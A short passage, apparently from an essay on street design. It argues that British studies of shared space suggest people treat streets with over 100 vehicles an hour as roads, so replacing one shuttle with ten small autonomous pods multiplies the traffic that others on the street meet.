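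If the British studies of mingling are right, people will probably treat a street with well over 100 vehicles an hour as a road, even if software makes every vehicle drive slowly, keep its distance and give way. A company that replaces one large shuttle with ten small pods may shorten its passengers' wait, but everyone else on the street will meet ten times as many vehicles.
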